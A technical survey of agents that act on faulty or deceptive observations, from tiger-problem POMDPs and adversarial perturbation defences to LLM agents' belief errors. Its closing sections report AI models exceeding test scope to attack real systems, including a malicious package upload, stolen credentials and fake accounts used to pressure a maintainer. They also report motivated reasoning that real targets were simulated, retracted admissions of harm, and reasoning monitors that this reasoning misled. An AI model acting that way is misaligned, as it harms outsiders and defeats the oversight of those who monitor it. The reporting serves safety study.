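The agent can do nothing or try one of five repairs, such as giving a suspect sensor less weight. Najafi and Mirzaei simulated 1,000 runs of 20 seconds for each method of choosing among these options.

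| How the agent chooses | Average return | Time to first correct repair of a noisy sensor | Share of time on the wrong action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the true condition | 99.4 | 0.02 s | 0% |
| Keeps a belief over conditions | 93.9 | 0.34 s | 8.7% |
| Repairs after two identical fault labels in a row | 81.6 | 0.58 s | 21.4% |
| Scores repairs from recent labels, without planning | 72.9 | 1.04 s | 63.7% |
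| Never repairs | 66.6 | Never | – |

The belief-based agent gets most of the benefit it would get from knowing the true condition. It loses the most on noisy sensors, since it starts the right repair for the other two faults within 0.05 seconds. When it is unsure whether the twin is normal or has a noisy sensor, it usually does nothing, which is right most of the time because the twin is usually normal.

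The comparison somewhat favours the belief-based agent. The two simpler repair rules must keep each chosen action for half a second, which probably explains part of their deficit. The belief-based agent also always has the classifier's true error rates. When Najafi and Mirzaei varied the classifier's accuracy, they computed a new policy for each level, so they never tested an agent that had the 79% figure wrong.

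### Keeping every state that fits

An adversary has no fixed error rates that a designer could put in the model. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore do without probabilities for the adversary's choices. Their agent assumes only that each observation lies within a distance ε of the true state, and it keeps the set M of all states that fit its history. At each step:

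1. It replaces every state in M with all the states that its last action could have led to.
2. It removes every state that is more than ε from the new observation.
3. It takes the action a that maximises the minimum of Q(m, a) over the states m in M. Here Q(m, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state m and acting well afterwards.

False observations can give an agent that allows for them more information than accurate ones. Suppose a robot is in a long corridor of numbered cells, and an adversary can shift each report of its position by one cell in either direction. After a report of 5, the robot knows it is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It then moves one cell to the right, so it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If it is actually in 6, an accurate report of 6 rules nothing out. The same happens after every further move, so accurate reports never reveal the robot's exact position. But if the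 adversary reports 7, the robot can rule out cell 5.

The worst-case rule can also keep an agent from ever finishing. If any tiger report may be false, the set always contains both doors, and opening either one has a worst case of −20. Listening seems to be worth 9 in both states, −1 for the report and +10 for opening the safe door afterwards, because Q is calculated as if the agent will know the state from then on. The agent therefore keeps listening forever without learning where the tiger is.

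Sun and Zheng prove that the gap between their pessimistic agent's performance under attack and the best agent's performance without an attack is at most proportional to ε. But the bound includes the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the bound is too loose to predict the loss in a real problem.

Their experiments used neural networks to approximate the set. In one task, an agent moves across a continuous area to find gold and avoid a bomb. Under a strong attack, an agent that applied the worst-case rule to every state within ε of the latest observation averaged −71. An ordinary agent that acted on a single estimate of the state, based on its history, averaged 45.7. An agent that combined the worst-case rule with the history averaged 176. Each average comes from only ten games, and the first two agents' scores varied widely.

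For the video game Pong, a diffusion model (a neural network that removes noise from images) cleaned each frame. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Under attack, the worst-case rule alone scored −21, cleaning alone scored 18.8, and the two together scored 19.3, so the worst-case rule added almost nothing to cleaning here. The cleaning also doesn't require the value of ε, and an agent trained against tiny alterations coped with ones 15 times as large.

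### What caution costs

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested the worst-case rule more thoroughly. Their main test is a five-by-five grid with gold worth 10 points, a bomb that subtracts 10, and a penalty of 1 point per step. The adversary can report the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one. A game stops after 1,000 steps, so an agent that reaches neither the gold nor the bomb loses 1,000 points.

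They trained 500 pairs of agents on this grid, ten on a continuous version, and five on balancing a pole on a cart. The table shows average scores. Each "matched" attacker targets the kind of agent it faces.

| Test | Ordinary agent | Worst-case agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small grid, no attacker | 7.35 | −687 |
| Small grid, matched attackers | −612 | −435 |
| Continuous grid, no attacker | 4.08 | 3.67 |
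| Continuous grid, matched attacker | −20.75 | 1.98 |
| Pole, no attacker | 500 | 500 |
| Pole, attacker that searches for harmful readings | 300 | 459 |

On the small grid, the worst-case agent did worse with no attacker than with attackers designed to defeat it. It hit the step limit in 69.7% of sampled games without an attacker. Its set contained 3.6 cells on average in those games, compared with 2.5 under attack, as the corridor example would suggest. Several of those cells are often close to the bomb, so the agent keeps avoiding a danger that isn't there. When Venkatesh and colleagues let the agent use the same learned values but trust its observations, it typically scored about 7. The poor performance therefore came from the worst-case rule rather than the learned values.

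They suggest using the rule only when the set is large or the best two actions are close in value. Set size would be a poor trigger on this grid, because the set is larger when observations are honest.

The results on the continuous grid look much better, but they depend on the settings. Venkatesh and colleagues did preliminary runs with three pairs of agents and a different training schedule, and the worst-case agent scored below zero without an attacker at every ε they tried. In a two-agent test on the pole task, the defence worked at an ε of 0.05, but the worst average score fell to 140 at 0.10 and to 9 at 0.15.

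Sun and Zheng had left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's set. When Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers that could see the set, the worst-case agent's score on the small grid fell from −159 to −435. Tests with attackers that couldn't see the set had made the defence look much stronger than it was.

They also trained an agent on attacked observations but let it act in the ordinary way afterwards. It scored −564 against matched attackers, little better than the −612 of an agent trained without attacks. Most of the protection therefore comes from applying the worst-case rule at each decision, which takes between 2 and 34 times as long as an ordinary choice.

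All this assumes that ε is right. In the earlier example, the robot must be in cell 5, 6 or 7 and is really in 6. If the adversary breaks the limit and reports 8, the robot concludes that it is in 7, the only one of those cells within one cell of the report. From then on, accurate reports are always one cell away from the robot's estimate, which is within the limit, so they never correct the error. If a report instead leaves no possible cell, the robot can tell that one of its assumptions is false. Setting ε too high avoids false certainty, but it enlarges the set of possible states and makes the agent more cautious.

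### Planning against a set of models

A robust POMDP has a set of possible models instead of a single one, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over the set. Sun and Zheng's approach corresponds to the set of all observation shifts of up to ε, with an adversary that can switch between shifts at every step. The states that the agent can't rule out when facing such an adversary are exactly the ones in M.

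A robust planner compares whole policies, so it would identify endless listening as useless. Sun and Zheng's rule instead finds the worst state separately for each action, so it can choose an action that no single state justifies.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* studies finite sets of models, such as those that result when experts disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. It shows that one can add the model's identity to the hidden state and let an adversary choose the initial belief. This is the same construction as the tiger agent's sensor variable, except that the adversary, rather than the designer, chooses r.

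If the sensor may be working or inverted, the adversary's best choice is r = 0.5, which is the same as tossing a coin before each game to decide whether the sensor is inverted. The robust agent then averages −5. An agent that knows r is 0.05 averages 5.0, so the robust agent scores 10 points lower because it doesn't assign a probability to the fault.

A small difference in return under the worst model can decide a robust planner's policy. Suppose listening has a fixed accuracy of either 60% or 85%. Acting on one report returns −3.00 at 60% and 4.50 at 85%, while waiting until one side leads by two reports returns −3.08 and 6.41. A robust planner therefore acts on one report, gaining 0.08 points at 60% accuracy but giving up 1.91 at 85%.

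It also matters whether the model can change during the task. Kraske and colleagues call a deviation "sticky" if it stays the same for the whole task, and "non-sticky" if it can depend on the history. Meeting the tiger helps the agent in later games only if the inversion is sticky. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* keeps the model fixed, and argues that methods designed for changing models are too cautious when the model is unknown but fixed. But Kraske and colleagues can evaluate a policy against non-sticky deviations in polynomial time, while their method for sticky ones can take exponential time.

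A robust policy's worst-case score across a set of possible models is a lower limit on how well it does in reality, but only if the true model is in the set. A policy optimized for a single model has no such guarantee. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) gives the example of an obstacle that could be in any of three places, where the best policy for any one location fails in at least one of the others.

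### Opponents who reason more deeply

When the observations are another agent's actions, they can mislead even if nobody tampers with them. An interactive POMDP includes the other agent in the hidden state, along with its goals and beliefs. Since the other agent may also be modelling the first, the models nest inside each other, and a practical agent has to limit the depth of nesting. A level −1 agent doesn't model other agents. A level 0 agent assumes that others are at level −1, and a level 1 agent assumes that they are at level 0, so no agent can represent an opponent at its own level or above.

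Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, show how a deeper reasoner exploits this limit in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver some share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and considers three kinds of sender:

- A random sender makes every offer with equal probability.
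- A sender with a threshold of 0.1 starts with low offers and raises them after a rejection, but gains nothing unless it keeps more than 10%.
- A sender with a threshold of 0.5 does the same but has to keep more than half.

Rejecting a low offer makes sense against a threshold sender, because the next offer will be higher. Against a random sender, rejecting an offer only loses money, so the receiver should accept every offer.

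A level 1 sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. Every offer is real, and the sender deceives only by choosing which offers to make. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

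The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. A random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers, so a long run of low offers isn't by itself evidence against randomness. But suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times. These offers total 1.6, whereas twelve offers from a random sender would total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The total is four standard deviations below average, but this doesn't change the receiver's belief because none of its other hypotheses fits the offers better.

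### Testing for an opponent outside the model

Alon and colleagues give the receiver a separate test that compares the sender's behaviour with each hypothesis on its own. It has two parts:

- *Typical behaviour.* The receiver simulates 200 series of offers from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the real series compresses unusually well or badly, it doesn't look like that kind of sender. Repeating the same low offer compresses too well to look random.
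- *Expected reward.* The receiver also simulates its total reward with each kind of sender, and checks whether the real total falls within the usual range.

If a kind of sender fails either part of the test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind, it concludes that its model doesn't cover the sender it faces, and it stops acting on its belief. In the ultimatum game, it then rejects every offer until the end. This hurts both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the rejections and has a reason to avoid triggering them.

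In simulations, the test reduced the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some generous ones. However, the receiver didn't always earn more. Without the test, it could expect about 0.1 per round. The test's best settings doubled that amount against the sender with a threshold of 0.1. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver earned less than 0.1 at all but the loosest settings, because the game soon broke down.

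False alarms are a serious problem. At the loosest setting, the reward check accepts totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a random sender has about a 20% chance of failing it in any round. The receiver repeats the check every round and never reinstates a rejected hypothesis, so the probability of a false alarm grows over the game. By the end, it was below one half at the loosest setting and close to 1 at the strictest. With a random sender, even the loosest setting reduced the receiver's average reward from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round.

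Alon and colleagues also assume that the deceiver knows how the test works. The level 1 sender therefore stays just inside the test's limits for as long as this is profitable, so the test reduces the deception but doesn't end it. The alarm can also go off when an opponent is unexpectedly generous or simply makes more random mistakes than the model allows.

### The same test in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues' second game shows deception at two levels. A row player and a column player choose at the same time, and the row player wins what the column player loses. The row player may know which of two games they are playing, but the column player does not, and neither sees the payoffs until the end. The table lists the row player's winnings when the column player chooses left, middle or right.

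| Row player's choice | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

Suppose the players are in game 1. A level −1 row player that knows this assumes the columns are equally likely and plays top, which averages 2, compared with 0.67 for bottom. A level 0 column player infers from this move that it is in game 1 and plays middle, so neither player wins anything.

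A level 1 row player starts with bottom instead. The column player infers game 2 and switches to left, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4. A level 2 column player expects this trick, so it plays right and wins 2 whenever the row player plays bottom. The row player can't model an opponent this sophisticated, so it attributes the column player's choices to chance and keeps losing.

With the anomaly test, the row player notices that no level 0 opponent would behave this way. Only the behaviour check can help, since the rewards are hidden. The row player then switches to top, the choice with the best worst case. The column player's best response is middle, and both get 0. This fallback works well here because the opponent does want the row player to lose.

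### What each agent has to know

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What happens if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor condition | Every likely fault, its effect on the observations, and its probability | The agent explains an unlisted fault as a listed one, or as a fact about the world |
| Set of possible states | The largest possible error in an observation | Too low a limit can rule out the truth for good, and too high a limit can paralyse the agent |
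| Robust POMDP | A set that contains the true model | The guarantee fails if the true model is missing, and one implausible model can dictate the policy |
| Anomaly test | How every ordinary opponent behaves, and how much deviation to allow | The agent treats harmless opponents as deceivers, or misses a deceiver that imitates an ordinary opponent well |

The anomaly test is the only one of these that doesn't require the designer to describe the deception, but it needs enough data. Suppose the tiger agent listens 20 times and abandons its belief if between 8 and 12 reports point left, because honest reports would rarely split so evenly, whichever door hides the tiger. This test detects random reports 74% of the time and gives a false alarm with honest reports 0.6% of the time. But when reports are random, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two hears four reports on average before acting,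 so it would usually act long before the test could help.

An agent also can't learn from an alarm alone how to respond. If the sensor is inverted, the reports look normal, but the probability of meeting the tiger in two consecutive games would be about 1 in 1,100 if the sensor were working. An agent with only an anomaly test can then stop listening and open doors at random, which averages −5 per game. An agent whose model includes inversion can reverse the reports, and it averages +6.41 per game once it is sure of the fault.

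## Language-model agents given false information

In an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the LLM generates each action from a text containing the agent's instructions and everything it has done and seen so far. The agent has no explicit observation model or list of states with probabilities, so its designer cannot add a faulty sensor to an observation model as the tiger agent's designer can.

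Researchers describe language-model agents as POMDP agents because the text these agents receive reveals only part of the world. Observations include web pages, files, program output and messages from colleagues. The hidden state is whatever these are about, such as whether a server is running or which drawer holds a key. The agent's belief about that state is implicit. In ReAct, a widely used design, the agent appends each action and observation to the text, and the LLM has to work out the current state again each time it chooses an action.

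An LLM agent's belief updating is not guaranteed to agree with Bayes' rule. *Belief-State Engine* points out that an LLM may act differently on two histories that justify the same belief, just because the observations are ordered or worded differently.

An LLM agent can acquire a false belief through false input or through a bad update. Suppose it has to fetch a knife. If an inventory wrongly lists a knife in the drawer and the agent goes to the drawer, it has updated soundly on false input. If the agent sees a knife on the table and keeps searching for one, it has failed to update properly on a true observation. These errors need opposite corrections, since the agent should have given less weight to the inventory and more to what it saw on the table.

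### Belief inertia

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the example of the overlooked knife in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They study agents that do household chores and science experiments in text-only simulations, and call this failure belief inertia.

To measure a belief, they append a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key in the box?", to the agent's history. An LLM gives every possible next word a score, and the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" is the log-odds of the two answers. They subtract the difference for the same question without any history, which removes a general tendency to answer one way. They then reverse the sign if the true answer is no, so a positive value means the history has moved the agent towards the truth.

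They applied this measure to 100 cases from ALFWorld, a household simulation, in which a trained agent had ignored its latest observation in its reasoning. The value was close to zero before the agent's last action and strongly negative after the action, before the agent saw the result. Seeing the result raised the value only slightly, leaving it negative. In terms of the two-step update, the agent confidently predicted the wrong outcome and then gave the observation too little weight to correct that prediction.

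The researchers picked these cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so the measurements don't show how common the problem is. A value of zero means that the history had no effect, not that the agent is at even odds, so an agent with a slightly negative value might still give the right answer. But when the researchers added a correct description of the world to the history, the values became positive and the agents succeeded much more often, which supports the diagnosis.

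The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent write down its belief as a short description of the world. After each action, the agent writes what it expects to see, compares this with what it saw, and revises the description, which then replaces most of the history. The table shows success rates without and with EVU on tasks that did not appear in training.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
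| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with ReAct | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek to reflect several times instead of using EVU, it wrote more text but succeeded in only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. The "estimate" isn't strictly a prediction, because in the paper's formulas the agent's input already includes the new observation.

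The method depends on good observations, and Wang and colleagues warn that beliefs may become unstable if feedback is noisy or ambiguous. An agent that learns to give more weight to its observations will also give more weight to false ones. Some inertia would make the naive tiger agent's confidence more accurate when only 60% of the reports it receives are correct.

### Belief traps

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, study agents that have to ask questions to find something out. They compare the LLM with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If b(s\*) is the probability that an agent gives to the truth, its distance from the answer is

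Ψ = −log b(s\*)

The agent's log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the truth, is 0 when it is certain of the truth, 0.69 at even odds and 4.6 when that probability is 1%.

Zou and colleagues mainly assume that an LLM's updates get worse as the distance Ψ between its belief and the truth grows. Beyond some distance, each update falls short of the ideal one by at least mΨ − c₀ on average, where m and c₀ are constants for that LLM. A single answer can reduce Ψ by only a limited amount, even for an ideal reasoner, so at some distance the shortfall cancels the progress. If an ideal update would reduce Ψ by 0.7, m is 0.2 and c₀ is zero, then once Ψ reaches 3.5 (a probability of 3% for the truth), further answers no longer help on average, even though they are all true. They call the region from this point on a belief trap.

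The tiger agent can't get trapped like this, because a correct report moves its log-odds by the same amount however wrong its belief is. Only experiments can show whether LLMs behave as the theory assumes. Zou and colleagues found the growing shortfall in two sizes of Qwen, on a task that involved estimating a person's taste in films.

They use the idea to improve their reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a reward only at the end of a run. If the agent asks a good question early and then gets stuck, the training may penalise that question along with everything after it. They therefore end a run once the agent seems stuck. They can't observe the trap directly, so they use a different warning sign for each task. The table shows scores out of 100 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without this early stopping, under three standard training algorithms.

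| Task | Warning sign | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a hidden number | A guess that earlier feedback rules out | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify hidden circuits | Three turns without eliminating a candidate | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a puzzling situation | Five "unknown" answers in a row | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
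| Estimate film preferences | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

These signs are rough proxies for the agent's belief. In number-guessing games, a guess that can't be right is sometimes the best way to narrow down the candidates. For the film tasks, the researchers have to know the true preferences, which is possible only in training.

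Some of the improvement is also unrelated to detecting traps. On the circuit task, ending runs at random with a 10% chance per turn raised PPO's score from 61.7 to 69.0, almost half as much as the proper rule did. With a 50% chance, the score fell to 13.2.

### Keeping the belief outside the language model

*Belief-State Engine* moves belief updating from the LLM to a separate program, which applies Bayes' rule to a POMDP model of the task. The LLM receives only the resulting probabilities, not the log of actions and observations, and chooses an action. Two histories that justify the same belief therefore give the LLM the same input. On the tiger problem and a planning task in a simulated computer network, this method improved the agent's returns, the calibration of its beliefs and the consistency of its decisions.

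The engine corrects unsound updates but does not protect against a false source, because its updates rely on the observation model being correct. If reports of the tiger's location are inverted, the engine becomes as confident in the wrong door as the naive agent.

Hiding the log could even make things worse. After the 53 "left" and 47 "right" reports from the earlier example, the engine would give the LLM only a near-certain probability for "left". An LLM with access to the reports might detect how evenly they split, but showing it the log would void the paper's guarantee. A designer could instead have the engine pass on the probability it had assigned to each report before the report arrived. Once the engine is nearly certain of a door, it predicts that only about three of the next 20 reports will contradict it, so ten contradictions would stand out, but inverted reports would still look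 normal.

A designer could also have the engine track how far to trust each source, as the tiger agent did when its model included the sensor's condition. Suppose the engine's record for a website amounts to nine true claims and one false one. The engine trusts the site's next yes-or-no claim at 90%, and that claim moves the log-odds by 2.2. If the next twenty claims prove true, trust rises to 97% and a claim moves the log-odds by 3.4. A patient deceiver can exploit this by telling the truth until a lie will have more effect. The engine also needs an independent way to check claims, or it can't learn which sources to trust.

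### Models told that they were in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The false statement was not meant to deceive the models, but it came from the source they had most reason to trust.

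In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic had taken such statements largely at face value and suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Under this explanation, the models updated their beliefs soundly but from false information.

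The September assessment rejects this explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't consider the question for the other 27%.

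A Bayesian agent could have used the copies' judgements to correct the false statement. Suppose the agent starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the copies, which judge 79% of real results to be real, would also judge half of simulated results to be real. Each judgement of a real result then moves the log-odds towards "real" by 0.18 on average, so about 39 such judgements would bring the agent to even odds, in a run that lasted almost 1,900 actions.

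This calculation treats the results as independent, which they weren't, so the agent would need more of them. A perfect copy of the internet would also produce the same results as the real one, so no number of results could settle the question. In another of the incidents, an internal research model concluded that it was using a full replica of the internet. It stopped its attack when it realised that this conclusion was wrong, but when researchers reran that part of the transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

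The timing in the Mythos 5 run also makes it hard to explain the attack as the result of a false belief, because the model became surer that nothing was real after it had chosen its plan. Researchers went back to many points in the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. This had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

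Such answers are an imperfect measure of belief. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, but 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

### Changing the evidence

The researchers also altered the tool results to see whether the model's actions would change. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and inserted signs that the connection was real or simulated. With unaltered results, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real in about 11% of cases. Signs of a real connection raised this to 88%, while false signs of a simulation reduced it to almost zero. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of cases whichever signs were inserted.

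An agent can reasonably ignore a change in its belief that doesn't cross a threshold for action. At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Going ahead then makes sense only if attacking a real target is less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% instead of making this argument. Across all the cases where it had admitted possible harm, it responded to the same question by retracting the admission 56% of the time and by stopping or limiting its actions 7% of the time.

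More explicit statements did change the model's behavior. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped all uploads by the original route, although in 22% of cases the model looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity came in between. Under Bayes' rule, a reminder of a fact that doesn't change would have the same weight in both cases.

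A false belief does seem to explain much of what Claude Opus 4.7 did in another incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue.

### The replay by the UK AI Security Institute

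Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. In this case, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

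Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulator without internet access. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the agent's history. The original summary had described real people as "personas", so the model could have treated its own earlier conclusion as new evidence. The researchers removed this wording, then added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

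With about four of these statements in place, Mythos 5 usually said when asked separately that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But adding statements did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run.

Wang and colleagues had run nearly the same test on their household agents by adding a true description of the world to the history. The agents then did much better, which is good evidence that false beliefs had caused their failures. By the same reasoning, a false belief about the maintainer doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued its attack in the replay.

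An explicit prohibition had far more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. If an agent prefers attacking to every alternative whether the maintainer is real or simulated, no observation about the maintainer will change what it does. A prohibition can still affect its behavior by changing how much it values the attack.

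Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They identified 15 invalid arguments that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so finding one should barely change the log-odds. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that the intended solution was to attack the maintainer. Every invalid argument favoured a simulated maintainer, whereas unbiased mistakes would sometimes have favoured a real one.

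They suspect that training rewards this kind of reasoning, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but the examples didn't become more frequent as training went on, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

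Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning, so these runs are weak evidence of how it would treat real people. Three newer Claude models tried to deliver an attack in at most 1% of runs, but they suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested.

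A model's stated belief can also mislead the systems that supervise it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The model's reasoning is an observation for such a monitor, and here it was false. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
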